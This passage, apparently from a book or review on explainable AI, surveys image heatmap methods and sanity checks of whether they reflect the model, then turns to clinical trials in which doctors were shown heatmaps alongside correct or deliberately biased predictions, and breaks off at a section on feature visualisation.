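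A direct test would show experts a mix of correct and incorrect predictions, with either XALIGN or a single SHAP chart, and count how many incorrect predictions they accepted. It would also need to count how many correct predictions they rejected, since a display full of disagreements could make people distrust everything.

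## Heatmaps on images and the tests of whether they reflect the model

Comparing two explanation methods, as XALIGN does, can't show whether either one describes the model. Researchers who study image classifiers test this more directly by damaging the model and checking whether the explanation changes. They have mostly tested heatmaps, also known as saliency maps, and some popular ones barely changed.

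### From a class score to a map

An image classifier computes a score for each possible label, such as "beagle", and predicts the label with the highest score. The simplest heatmap shows the gradient of one label's score S, meaning how fast S would change if a given pixel became slightly brighter:

E(x) = ∂S/∂x

If a tiny model computes S = 3x₁ − 2x₂ from two pixels, the gradient is 3 for the first pixel and −2 for the second for every image. In a deep network, the gradient varies from image to image. It can also jump between neighbouring pixels, so gradient maps tend to look like scattered specks.

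Guided backpropagation gives cleaner pictures. Software normally finds the gradient by working backwards through the network, one layer at a time. Many networks contain ReLUs, units that pass on positive numbers and turn negative ones into zero. Guided backpropagation does the same to the gradients on the way back. If f is a ReLU's output and R the gradient arriving from the layer above, it passes on:

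R if f > 0 and R > 0, otherwise 0

An ordinary backward pass would keep a gradient of −2 at an active unit, but guided backpropagation sets it to zero. The resulting heatmap is sharper but no longer shows the true gradient.

Grad-CAM starts from the network's last convolutional layer, which produces a set of small grids called feature maps. Each grid records where in the image some pattern occurs. Let Aᵏᵢⱼ be the value of feature map k in cell (i, j), and Z the number of cells. Grad-CAM gives each feature map a weight, which is its average gradient, and then adds up the weighted maps:

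αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢ Σⱼ ∂S/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ

heatᵢⱼ = max(0, Σₖ αₖ Aᵏᵢⱼ)

Suppose two feature maps have weights 0.5 and −0.2. A cell where their values are 4 and 5 gets 0.5 × 4 − 0.2 × 5 = 1. A cell with values 0 and 5 gets −1, which becomes 0, so the map shows only evidence in favour of the label.

Grad-CAM maps are coarse because these grids are small. For an image of 224 × 224 pixels, a common type of network ends with a grid of 7 × 7 cells, each covering a square 32 pixels wide. The software stretches the grid over the image, so the map is blurry and shows no detail finer than a cell. Guided Grad-CAM adds detail by multiplying the stretched map by the guided backpropagation map.

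Two other methods modify the plain gradient. SmoothGrad averages the gradients of many copies of the image with random noise added. Integrated gradients averages gradients along a path from a baseline image, often entirely black, to the real one, then multiplies this average by the difference between the two images. Black pixels therefore always score zero when the baseline is black.

### Drawing choices

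A designer has to turn the numbers these methods produce into colours. A few pixels usually have much larger gradients than the rest, and according to *SmoothGrad* (2017), a map can come out almost entirely black unless the software caps these values. *Understanding Impacts of High-Order Loss Approximations and Features in Deep Learning Interpretation* (2019) describes a common recipe, which is to take absolute values, add up the three colour channels, cap the result at the 99th percentile and rescale it to run from 0 to 1. Taking absolute values hides whether a pixel raised or lowered the score.

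Rescaling each heatmap separately can make weak evidence look strong. If the largest value in every map gets the darkest shade, a map that peaks at 0.02 looks as intense as one that peaks at 2. Tětková, Dreier and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in explaining deep learning models for data with biological variation*, drew one explanation of a diseased barley grain with four scalings. They recommend using the same scale for a whole set of images. SHAP charts need a common axis for the same reason. Nearly empty Grad-CAM maps are an extreme case. *Visual Explanations from Deep Networks via Riemann-Stieltjes Integrated Gradient-based Localization* (2022) warns that rescaling them means dividing by almost zero, which gives unreliable pictures.

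Smoothing and overlay strength also affect what a viewer sees. The code published with *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations* (2022) selects the pixels above 75% of the map's maximum, blurs them, and gives them four times the weight of the rest. It then applies a rainbow colour scale and blends the result equally with the photograph. These steps make the picture easier to read, but a viewer can't tell how much of a smooth bright area comes from the blur.

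*Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations* (Zhao, Li and Berger, 2023) tested how display choices affect people by asking them to judge whether Grad-CAM maps lined up with the object in a photograph. Their answers differed significantly depending on whether the maps appeared as plain masks, contour lines or full heatmaps. People were also more willing to accept maps that covered too much than maps that covered too little, so a designer could win approval for a map just by enlarging the highlighted area.

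### Randomising the model

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) introduced two tests of whether a map depends on what the model has learned.

The first test randomises the model's weights. A heatmap that reflects the model should then change substantially. The researchers took a trained network and made a heatmap for an image. They replaced the weights of the top layer, the one nearest the output, with random numbers and made the map again. They repeated this for each layer down until nothing the network had learned was left. For Inception v3, a large classifier of everyday photographs, this took 17 stages. They also tried randomising each layer on its own, leaving the others as trained.

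In the second test, the researchers shuffled the training labels and trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. Such a network can only guess on new images, because it has learned no real connection between images and labels. The researchers then compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

Gradient maps and Grad-CAM passed both tests, but guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM failed. Their maps did not change no matter how much of the network the researchers randomised, and guided backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit after the network was trained on shuffled labels.

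Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. The outline of a bird remained visible after several stages of randomisation, and the maps stayed similar when the researchers ignored plus and minus signs. When they included the signs, the correlation fell to zero almost at once. *A Note about* (Sundararajan and Taly, 2018), a reply to an earlier paper by the same researchers who ran this test, had already attributed the apparent similarity to ignoring signs and including pixels whose score is always zero. A map drawn with only absolute values may therefore keep a viewer from noticing that the model is broken.

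The maps that failed looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that marks sharp changes in brightness without a trained model. Adebayo and colleagues explain the resemblance using a network with a single layer of 3 × 3 filters followed by ReLUs. In this network, the gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the nine surrounding units are active. In a patch of plain sky, the same units are active everywhere, so the gradient is constant. At the edge of a wing, the pattern of active units changes, so the gradient changes too, even when the filters are random.

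A heatmap that highlights edges looks convincing because the edges outline the objects in the photograph. A person who knows that the label is "bird" expects the model to rely on the bird, and takes an outline of the bird as confirmation.

### Objections and revisions

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the test's outcome depends on the images. A picture of a handwritten digit is blank apart from the digit, so the correct map for a trained network highlights the digit. An untrained network may also respond mainly to the digit for the same reason, and the two maps can then match even if the method works properly.

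Yona and Greenfeld designed tasks in which the correct map would differ from an untrained network's map. In one, each image combined two small photographs, one from a group of five categories that included espresso and banana, and the other from a group of five that included baboon and payphone. The correct label was always the category from the first group, so a trained network had to ignore the other photograph. They trained a network to about 77% accuracy. For an espresso beside a baboon, its guided backpropagation map highlighted only the espresso, while the map from a network with random weights highlighted both. Plain gradients gave the same pattern.

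This disproves the claim that guided backpropagation can never reflect what a model has learned, although the evidence consists of example maps compared by eye. It is less reassuring for someone using the method on ordinary photographs with one central object, because a broken model and a working one gave similar maps for those images. Yona and Greenfeld conclude that the test is so easy to pass that it doesn't help anyone choose between methods.

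Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found that the test gives high scores to maps that change. Random noise always changes, so a meaningless map can get an excellent score. They also argue that a faithful map should stay partly the same when only the upper layers are randomized. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, the upper layers can't use it, and the lake should be blank in the maps from before and after randomization. In another type of test, they covered parts of the image in the order given by the map and tracked how the prediction changed. Guided backpropagation did substantially better than plain gradients, which reversed the original ranking.

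The argument about lower layers applies only while some trained layers remain, so it doesn't explain why a guided backpropagation map would survive randomising the whole network. It seems reasonable to treat failing the test as a warning sign, especially when debugging a model, without assuming that a better score means a better map.

Results also vary with the network. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023) tested heatmap methods on detectors, which are programs that find and label several objects in one image. Guided backpropagation did badly with Faster R-CNN but as well as integrated gradients with EfficientDet-D0. EfficientDet-D0 has no ReLUs, so guided backpropagation has nothing to alter and returns the gradient.

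Researchers still use the weight test in 2026, with some changes. *Playing the network backward* (2026) omits one of the original similarity measures because of Binder and colleagues' criticism. *GNN-VIEW* (2026) found that integrated gradients did fairly well on a weather model. *FedXCrop* (2026), on crop diseases, shows why the test remains useful. After the researchers randomised the final classifier, the correlation with the original maps was only 0.39 for Grad-CAM but 0.75 for SmoothGrad. SmoothGrad had pointed at diseased spots more often, which would normally count in its favour, but the high correlation suggests that much of its map came from the look of the leaf and not from what the classifier had learned.

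### Noticing that a model is faulty

A randomised network makes useless predictions, so its fault is obvious without a heatmap. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) also tested faults that are harder to spot. In one test, every training photograph of a bird had a sky background and every photograph of a dog had a bamboo forest background. The network learned to recognise the backgrounds, and could tell sky from bamboo 97% of the time with no animal present. The heatmaps correctly highlighted the backgrounds.

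Heatmaps were less useful for finding wrong labels. The researchers gave 10% of the training images the wrong label, then compared each image's map with the map from a network trained on the correct label. The maps were nearly the same, with similarity scores between 0.73 and 0.99.

The researchers then asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company selling a dog-breed classifier. Each person saw photographs, predictions and heatmaps, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend the model for sale. The table gives the median ratings.

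| Model | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fault | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Relies on the background | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Trained with wrong labels | 1 | 2 | 1 |

People firmly rejected the model trained with wrong labels, but mainly because its predictions were wrong. They disagreed about the model that relied on the background. Most said that its heatmap did not highlight what they expected, yet some still recommended it. Their doubts suggest that heatmaps can help with a fault this visible, but everyone saw heatmaps, so the study can't show how people would have rated the models without them.

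### Confirming a suspected shortcut

A background that gives away the answer is a spurious correlation, or shortcut, meaning a pattern in the training data with no real connection to the task. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues distinguish between engineers who suspect a particular shortcut and want to check for it, and engineers who don't know that one exists.

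The researchers trained networks to estimate bone age from hand X-rays, and added a hospital tag to every training image of a child before puberty. To check whether a network had learned this shortcut, they added the tag to other X-rays and measured how often the prediction switched to "pre-puberty". They classed networks that switched more than 85% of the time as relying on the tag, and those that switched less than 10% of the time as normal. They did the same with knee X-rays and photographs of dogs.

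The table shows how similar the heatmaps were. By the researchers' rule of thumb, 0.2 to 0.4 is weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 is moderate and anything above 0.75 is high.

| Comparison | Gradient, hands | Guided backpropagation, hands | Gradient, dogs | Guided backpropagation, dogs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model relies on the tag, image has the tag: similarity to a map marking only the tag | 0.65 | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.88 |
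| Normal model, image has the tag: similarity to a map marking only the tag | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.81 |
| Image has no tag: similarity between the two models' maps | 0.37 | 0.75 | 0.42 | 0.64 |

A highlighted tag is poor evidence that the model uses it. If an engineer suspects the tag and chooses images that contain it, the heatmaps will tend to highlight it both when the model uses it (first row) and when the model ignores it (second row). For gradient maps of dogs, the normal model's maps matched the tag slightly better than those of the model that uses it.

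A simpler way to check whether a model relies on a tag is to paste the tag onto other images and count how many predictions change. The researchers used this check to sort their networks. It measures the model's reliance directly and needs no heatmap.

### Discovering an unsuspected shortcut

An engineer who doesn't suspect the tag may inspect only X-rays without one. High similarity in the third row of the table means that the faulty model's maps look normal, so the engineer gets no warning. Guided backpropagation did worst on this measure, although it was best at marking a tag that was present.

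Gradient maps from the two models were only weakly similar, so the shortcut did affect the maps. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanations may be able to detect unknown shortcuts. But an engineer usually has one model and no normal version to compare it with. Even if the map looked odd, it couldn't show the engineer a tag that isn't in the image.

Some shortcuts are hard to see even when an engineer knows about them. When Adebayo and colleagues blurred the backgrounds of one category instead of adding a tag, it was hard to tell from any of the heatmap methods that the model relied on the blur. The researchers also mention a real network for detecting hip fractures that relied on the type of scanner, which has no particular location in an image.

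They also tested 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model. Some were warned about possible shortcuts. As before, participants rated from 1 to 5 whether they would recommend a dog-breed model. For models that relied on a shortcut, people who saw only predictions gave a median rating of 4, whether or not they had been warned. With SmoothGrad heatmaps, the median was 3 in both groups. The heatmaps made people more cautious, but not enough to reject a faulty model.

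Only one group rejected it, with a median of 2. These people had been warned and used TCAV, which measures how much a prediction depends on a concept the user names. TCAV can confirm a suspicion, but only if the user has already thought of the concept to test.

### Models that compute their own maps

Some recent image classifiers borrow an idea from glassbox models and make the map part of the prediction. In *MedicalPatchNet* (2026), Wienholt, Kuhl and colleagues divide a chest X-ray into 64 square patches. The same network examines each patch separately and gives it a score zᵢ for each finding, such as fluid around the lungs. The model averages the scores and converts the result to a probability with the standard function σ:

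probability = σ( (1/64) Σᵢ zᵢ )

The heatmap shows the 64 scores, with red for patches that count towards the finding and blue for those that count against it. The prediction depends only on these scores.

The restriction reduced accuracy only slightly. Wienholt and colleagues trained the model on 223,414 X-rays and compared it with an ordinary network of the same type. Across the ten findings with outlines drawn by radiologists, the AUC was 0.907 for MedicalPatchNet and 0.908 for the ordinary network. Across all 14 categories, it was 0.902 against 0.911.

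The brightest point of MedicalPatchNet's map fell inside the radiologists' outline 48.5% of the time, compared with 37.6% for Grad-CAM on the ordinary network and 81.4% for a radiologist. But when the researchers compared whole highlighted areas and counted only correctly detected findings, a variant called Grad-CAM++ overlapped more with the outlines than MedicalPatchNet did (0.238 against 0.168).

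Neither measure tests faithfulness, as Wienholt and colleagues point out with a thought experiment. Suppose every X-ray with a fracture carries the letter R, every other X-ray carries an L, and the network reads only the letters. A faithful heatmap would highlight the letters and never hit a fracture, while one that highlighted bones at random would sometimes hit a fracture by chance. The case for MedicalPatchNet's faithfulness therefore rests on how it calculates its output, not on its hit rate.

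In one example, the model wrongly diagnosed a collapsed lung, and its map traced a chest tube, which doctors use to treat that condition. Three post hoc methods applied to the ordinary network also highlighted the tube. So ordinary heatmaps can expose a shortcut too, if it is visible and someone looks at the right image.

A patch-based model can't recognise a condition that requires combining distant parts of the image, such as congestion that shows up as an enlarged heart and changes in both lungs. A bias across the whole image, such as one scanner maker's contrast settings, would affect all the patches alike and be hard to notice. Because each patch goes through an ordinary neural network, the map doesn't show what within the patch mattered.

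Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2025), in *Disentangling Visual Transformers*, apply a similar idea to everyday photographs. A vision transformer normally lets image patches exchange information at every layer. Their Hindered Transformer (HiT) blocks most of this exchange and computes its final score by adding up contributions from patches. HiT was 75.0% accurate on ImageNet, a standard set of photographs, compared with 81.1% and 83.6% for two ordinary transformers of similar size. The drop in accuracy is much larger than for chest X-rays, perhaps because classifying everyday scenes depends more on context.

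To test the maps, the researchers started from a blank image and restored its regions in each map's order of importance. The model's confidence should rise quickly if the order is right. Average confidence during this process was 0.57 with HiT's own map and 0.49 with a Grad-CAM map of the same model. However, the contributions HiT assigns to patches are not fully independent. The attention weights that determine how much each patch counts depend on the other patches, so removing one patch can change the contributions of the rest.

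In photographs of birds, the centre of HiT's map fell inside a box around the bird 93.4% of the time. This figure is less impressive than it sounds, because photographers usually put the bird near the middle, where the centre of an evenly spread map would also fall. Jeanneret and colleagues acknowledge that the maps show where the model found its evidence but not which features it used. If the map highlights the wing, a viewer still has to guess whether the wing's colour, shape or pattern decided the answer.

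## Clinicians shown heatmaps with correct and biased predictions

Doctors have to make the same kind of guess when a heatmap highlights part of an X-ray. US regulators have encouraged developers to make the logic of medical AI visible so that clinicians can review it and catch mistakes. In December 2023, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan published a randomised trial in the medical journal JAMA that tested whether heatmaps help clinicians do this. They found no clear evidence that heatmaps kept clinicians from being misled by a biased model.

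### The JAMA trial

The 457 participants were doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants who treat hospital patients in 13 US states. In an online survey, they read vignettes (short case descriptions) about patients with acute respiratory failure. Each vignette included the patient's symptoms, physical examination, laboratory results and chest X-ray. For each patient, clinicians judged separately whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was a cause.

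Clinicians judged the first two of the nine vignettes without AI, and 73.0% of these judgements were correct. The next six came with a model's predictions. Three used a reasonably accurate model, and three used models that the researchers had deliberately biased. One of the biased models gave patients aged 80 or over a high likelihood of pneumonia. About half the clinicians, chosen at random, also saw heatmaps. The ninth vignette came with advice from a hypothetical colleague.

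The table gives the change from baseline in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Predictions | Without heatmaps | With heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| Sound model | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased model | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

With sound predictions, heatmaps seemed to raise clinicians' accuracy by 1.5 points, but the two intervals overlap so much that this could easily be chance. With biased predictions, heatmaps added 2.3 points, with an interval from −2.7 to 7.2, so they may have recovered more than half of the lost accuracy or made things slightly worse. But they clearly did not make the biased models safe to use, because clinicians who saw heatmaps still did worse than they had with no AI.

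A loss of 11.3 points amounts to about one extra wrong judgement for every three patients. Most of the loss was in specificity, the share of patients without a condition whom clinicians correctly judge not to have it. The biased models mainly led clinicians to diagnose illnesses the patients did not have.

### Why highlighted bones raised no alarm

*Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, a University of Michigan news article about the trial, describes one of the misleading cases. The researchers had trained a model to predict age from X-rays and presented its output as a prediction of pneumonia. Some clinicians diagnosed pneumonia in a patient who did not have it, even though the heatmap highlighted bones outside the lungs, where low bone density is a sign of age.

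This heatmap seems to have described the model correctly, so a more faithful one would not have helped. Jabbour told The Hospitalist, a news outlet for hospital doctors, that the team had thought such heatmaps were obvious and expected clinicians to stop relying on the predictions.

Clinicians know that pneumonia is in the lungs, but they also had to realise that highlighted bones meant a faulty model, and then disregard its prediction. According to Healthcare Dive, nearly 67% of participants did not know that AI models could be systematically biased. Someone who doesn't know this may assume the heatmap is imprecise, or that the model has found something a person would miss. Jabbour and colleagues also suggest that clinicians may need more training with explanations, and that text might work better than images. The trial did not vary training or compare heatmaps with text, so it can't show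 which of these possible reasons is right.

A heatmap also does not show why a region matters. Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, call this the interpretability gap. A dermatologist who finds a suspicious feature in the highlighted part of a mole will assume that the model used it, although the model may have responded to something else there. In the pneumonia case, the heatmap contained no information about age.

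Doctors may not look at explanations more closely when advice seems wrong. In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI recommendations* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024), 19 intensive care doctors worked in a simulated hospital room with a mannequin, a monitor and a nurse. They chose doses of fluid and a blood-pressure drug for a patient with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They then saw an AI's recommendation with four explanations, none of them a heatmap, and could change the doses. The researchers had deliberately made some recommendations dangerous.

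Eye-tracking glasses recorded where the doctors looked. They looked at the AI screen an average of 962 times when the advice was unsafe and 704 times when it was safe. Nearly all of the extra looks were at the recommendation itself. They looked at each explanation an average of 94 times with unsafe advice and 75 times with safe advice, but the study was too small to distinguish this difference from chance. Doctors' ratings of how useful they found each explanation did not correlate with how much they had looked at it.

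Jabbour recommends checking models for bias before hospitals use them. For the pneumonia model, comparing its predictions for older and younger patients with their actual diagnoses would probably have exposed the fault without a heatmap. This would also spare clinicians from finding it one patient at a time.

### Neurosurgeons and brain scans

The biased models in the trial were an extreme case, but heatmaps may add little to an ordinary model's predictions too. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) describes a study by Jin and colleagues in which 35 neurosurgeons graded tumours from 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time on their own, 87.7% with the model's prediction, and 88.5% with the prediction and a SmoothGrad heatmap. The gain from adding the heatmap was not statistically significant. Heatmaps changed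 some decisions, but 31% of those changes were wrong, which helps explain the small gain.

Ud Din and colleagues' review found that explanations had a positive effect in 23 of the 34 studies that measured decisions (68%), and it counts this study among the 23. It cites the rise from 82.5% to 88.5%, but 5.2 of those 6 percentage points came from the predictions. The 68% figure therefore probably overstates the benefit of explanations.

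### Named criteria with outlined regions

Chanda and colleagues tried to close the interpretability gap by showing dermatologists the reason for each prediction as well as the relevant part of the image. Their system examines magnified photographs of skin and distinguishes melanoma, a dangerous cancer, from ordinary moles.

Fourteen dermatologists first annotated 3,611 photographs whose diagnoses they already knew. They chose criteria from a standard list, such as grey patterns or black dots near the edge, and outlined where each one appeared. The researchers trained a network to detect these criteria instead of predicting the diagnosis directly. The system then diagnoses melanoma if the network finds at least two melanoma criteria.

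The display names each criterion and draws a white outline around the region with the highest Grad-CAM values. The team rejected rainbow heatmaps because the dermatologists they consulted complained that the colours hid the mole and forced them to keep switching back to the original photograph. The outlines keep the mole visible but lose detail about which parts of the region mattered most.

In the study, 116 clinicians, nearly all dermatologists, diagnosed the same photographs in three rounds at least two weeks apart. They worked first without AI, then with its predictions, and finally with predictions and explanations. Their balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of melanomas and the share of moles they identified correctly, rose from 66.2% without AI to 72.3% with predictions and 73.2% with predictions and explanations. The second increase was not statistically significant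 (p = 0.34).

The clinicians became more confident in their diagnoses and trusted the system more. Chanda and colleagues report average increases of 12% in confidence and 18% in trust, but these numbers seem to be averages of the percentage changes for each photograph. Such averages can overstate increases, because a rise from 2 to 4 counts as 100% while a fall from 4 to 2 counts as only 50%. The mean scores for both rose by just 0.2 to 0.3 points on a ten-point scale.

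When the system was wrong, clinicians still agreed with it 63.0% of the time without explanations and 67.9% with them, although this increase may be due to chance. The display labelled the evidence for each criterion as stronger or weaker, but clinicians trusted predictions with weaker evidence just as much (6.96 against 6.95 out of 10).

A second study, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025), had a better result. It recorded the eye movements of 76 dermatologists, some through a webcam at home and some with a dedicated device on site. Each diagnosed 16 photographs with predictions alone and then, about three weeks later, the same 16 with explanations. Balanced accuracy rose from 79.9% to 82.7% (p = 0.013).

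| Participants | No AI | Prediction | Prediction and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital clinicians, sound model | 73.0% | 75.9% | 77.4% |
| Neurosurgeons | 82.5% | 87.7% | 88.5% |
| Dermatologists, first study | 66.2% | 72.3% | 73.2% |
| Dermatologists, second study | – | 79.9% | 82.7% |

Chanda and colleagues offer several reasons for the improvement over their first study. Participants only had to make a diagnosis, without rating their trust and confidence. The model was more accurate, and the display showed only the criterion with the strongest evidence. Any of these could have helped, but the gain is small, at less than half a photograph per person. The gain was not significant among the 25 people tested on site, though a test with so few people could easily miss an effect of this size.

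The order of the rounds is a bigger problem, because everyone saw the explanations last and no group assessed the photographs again with predictions alone. Practice could therefore explain some or all of the gain. Chanda and colleagues consider memory an unlikely cause, because radiologists are poor at recognising images they have seen before. That doesn't rule out other effects of practice, such as getting used to the task.

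### A reason the doctor can check

Unlike a plain heatmap, the dermatologists' displays name criteria and outline where they appear, which could plausibly help. If the text mentions black dots near the edge, a dermatologist can look inside the outline to see whether they are there. Vasconcelos and colleagues' maze experiments suggest that explanations reduce over-reliance when they make an answer easy to check. Dermatologists also already use these criteria. But no study has given one group named criteria and another a heatmap of the same predictions, so the evidence doesn't show that these differences raise accuracy.

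In the first system, the diagnosis also follows from the displayed criteria by a known rule. This last step is as readable as a glassbox model, although a neural network still detects the criteria. In the second system, the researchers gave the network separate outputs for the diagnosis and the criteria so that it could also learn from photographs without annotations. Doctors had better results with this second system, but nothing guarantees that the criteria it displays led to its diagnosis.

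Neither design would reliably expose a fault like the one in the pneumonia model. If a system's explanations can only include items from a medical list, they can't show that it relied on a patient's age or a ruler in the photograph. In the second system, such a shortcut could change the diagnosis while the display still listed legitimate medical criteria.

Fitting the explanation to medical knowledge after training carries a similar risk. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (He, Ying and colleagues, 2026) does this for a model that recommends insulin doses. Its method resembles SHAP but also scores pairs of inputs. It fits the scores to the model's outputs and penalises scores that break rules drawn from clinical guidelines. Junior clinicians chose doses more accurately with the system's help, but senior clinicians' accuracy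 barely changed.

With the penalty, the explanations make more sense to a doctor. But if the model has learned something medically wrong, the penalty makes the scores reflect the model's behaviour less accurately. For the 1990s pneumonia data, such an explanation might have hidden the learned rule that asthma lowers the risk of death.

### Radiologists and imprecise maps

A more basic complaint from radiologists is that heatmaps often highlight the wrong place. In a study that Ud Din and colleagues describe, ten radiologists rated several heatmap methods poorly for finding prostate lesions on MRI scans. They found the maps hard to interpret and of no clinical use, mainly because the highlighted locations were inaccurate. In another study, seven radiologists responded well to interactive explanations based on medical concepts for the same task, but both studies were small and they differed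 in other ways.

Mammograms are another difficult case because the signs of cancer can be tiny specks of calcium. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Mammography* (Pesapane, Rotili and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of three heatmap methods, including Grad-CAM. Each heatmap's brightest point fell on the lesion between 30% and 41% of the time. The methods did hardly any better when the model had correctly detected a cancer, so the model's mistakes don't explain why the heatmaps missed. Grad-CAM's coarse grid may be part of the reason.

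A scattered map can still be accurate. One analysis in the review examined heatmaps for a model that predicts whether a woman will develop breast cancer in later years. The heatmaps concentrated on small areas when the cancer was less than about a year away, but reflected general characteristics of the breast, such as density, when it was more than three years away. There may be no lesion to highlight that early, so a radiologist who expects one could reject an accurate map.

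None of the 14 mammography studies tested whether explanations changed what radiologists decided. In five of them, the only evidence offered for the explanations was that they looked plausible.

### Giving doctors wrong advice on purpose

Ud Din and colleagues found 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of medical images. The median study had ten clinicians. Their review does not include the JAMA trial, which had more than half as many participants as all 51 studies combined.

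Clinicians generally liked the explanations. Of the 33 studies that measured trust directly, 24 reported an increase, and 20 of the 22 that measured usefulness had positive results. But only six studies explicitly tested safety, for example by including wrong predictions on purpose. Two found that explanations helped, two found that they did harm, one found no effect and one had mixed results.

In one of the two studies that found harm, ten clinicians followed the model 86% of the time, even on cases chosen because the model had misclassified them. In the other, with 28 clinicians diagnosing breast cancer, more detailed explanations made diagnoses less accurate. A larger experiment, which the review discusses but does not count among its 51 studies, gave 92 radiologists suggestions about mammograms. Neither heatmaps nor heatmaps with added numerical details reduced their reliance on wrong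 suggestions. The researchers had drawn these explanations by hand, so a poor explanation algorithm can't have caused this.

In both positive studies, doctors compared alternatives. One gave ten clinicians evidence for and against a diagnosis. The other showed 16 readers similar past cases, and their accuracy rose from 78.8% to 80.9%. Ud Din and colleagues suggest that comparing cases makes people think, whereas they only have to look at a heatmap. This explanation is reasonable, but larger studies need to test it. The review's strongest evidence for such methods comes from 118 people who were not medical experts.

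The review also favours explanations based on medical concepts, such as the dermatologists' criteria. But in one of its own studies, explanations using medical attributes and typical examples made six clinicians more confident in both correct and incorrect predictions, so familiar medical terms may make wrong answers more convincing.

### From vignettes to patients

A vignette gives a clinician a fixed set of facts about a patient they never meet. In a hospital, the clinician could examine the patient again, see whether a treatment was working and ask a colleague. Nagendran and colleagues note that even their simulated room allowed none of this. Any of these checks could reveal a wrong prediction, so the JAMA trial may overestimate the harm that biased models would cause in practice.

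The trial may also understate the harm, because participants answered an online survey with no other patients waiting. Rohan Khera and colleagues warned in an accompanying editorial that time pressure would probably make clinicians' errors worse, as AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports. Participants were also younger than average for their professions, so they may not have been typical.

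Half the photographs in the dermatology studies showed melanomas, but most moles that dermatologists see are harmless. The fraud studies showed that such a difference in the mix of cases can change which display looks best. The dermatologists in the second study also did not have the patient information they would have in a clinic, such as age or medical history.

Only four of the 51 studies in Ud Din and colleagues' review took place in real or nearly real clinical work. In one, 45 emergency doctors received predictions and Grad-CAM heatmaps for chest X-rays during the COVID-19 pandemic but did not change their diagnoses, although the model was accurate. In another, at three medical centres, explanations shown during ultrasound scans of narrowed neck arteries were associated with significantly better diagnoses. The review found no study that measured whether patients were healthier as a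 result.

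## Images and text examples of what an internal unit responds to

To learn what a model found in the region a heatmap highlights, a viewer can look at inputs that make a single unit inside the network respond strongly and work out what they have in common. For an image model, the display is a set of pictures. For a language model, it is a set of text passages, usually with a short label written by another model. Both displays are global, meaning they describe how the unit behaves across many inputs rather than explain a single output.

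### Growing an image from noise

Feature visualisation creates a picture for a unit from scratch. Let a(x) be the unit's activation, meaning the number it outputs, for the image x. The software searches for the image with the highest value of:

a(x) − λR(x)

The method starts from random noise, calculates how a small change to each pixel would affect this value, adjusts every pixel slightly in the direction that raises it, and repeats. If it maximised a(x) alone, the result would usually look like noise to a person. R(x) is a regularisation term that penalises images for looking unnatural, and λ sets how much the penalty counts. One common penalty grows with the differences between neighbouring pixels, which favours smooth shapes. Many versions also shift or rotate the image slightly between steps, so that only patterns that survive these movements remain.

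The finished pictures often contain recognisable eyes, fur or wheels. But a viewer can't tell how much of a natural-looking picture comes from the unit rather than from the penalty the designer chose.

### Predicting a unit's response

If the pictures are informative, people who have seen them should be able to predict what else activates the unit. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues tested this in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better Than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020), using units from Inception V1, a classifier of everyday photographs. Ten people saw reference images for a unit and then chose which of two new photographs would activate it strongly.

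With synthetic reference images, participants chose correctly 82% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. With ordinary photographs that strongly activated the unit, which the study included only as a simple baseline, they scored 92% and answered several seconds faster. In a second experiment with 23 people, those who saw just one reference image at a time were correct 73% of the time with photographs and 65% with synthetic images. Experts did no better than lay people in that experiment.

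These scores are close to the best anyone could expect, because each pair contained one photograph from the top of the unit's range and one from the bottom. The experiments don't show how well people can predict responses in the middle of that range.

Supporters of synthetic images replied that photographs contain misleading correlations. If a unit's top photographs all show dogs, a viewer can't tell whether it responds to the eyes or to the whole face. An optimised image should isolate the part that matters. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested this with 323 crowd workers in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* They took a photograph that strongly activated a unit and made two copies, each with a greyish square covering a different place. One square reduced the activation as much as possible and the other as little as possible.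 The workers had to pick the copy that still activated the unit strongly.

Participants were right about 67% of the time with synthetic images, and between 66% and 67% with photographs or other kinds of reference image. Those with no reference images scored 60%, presumably because covering the main object usually lowers the unit's response. The synthetic images therefore helped a little, but showed no advantage over the other reference images on a task that was supposed to suit them.

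### Pictures disconnected from normal behaviour

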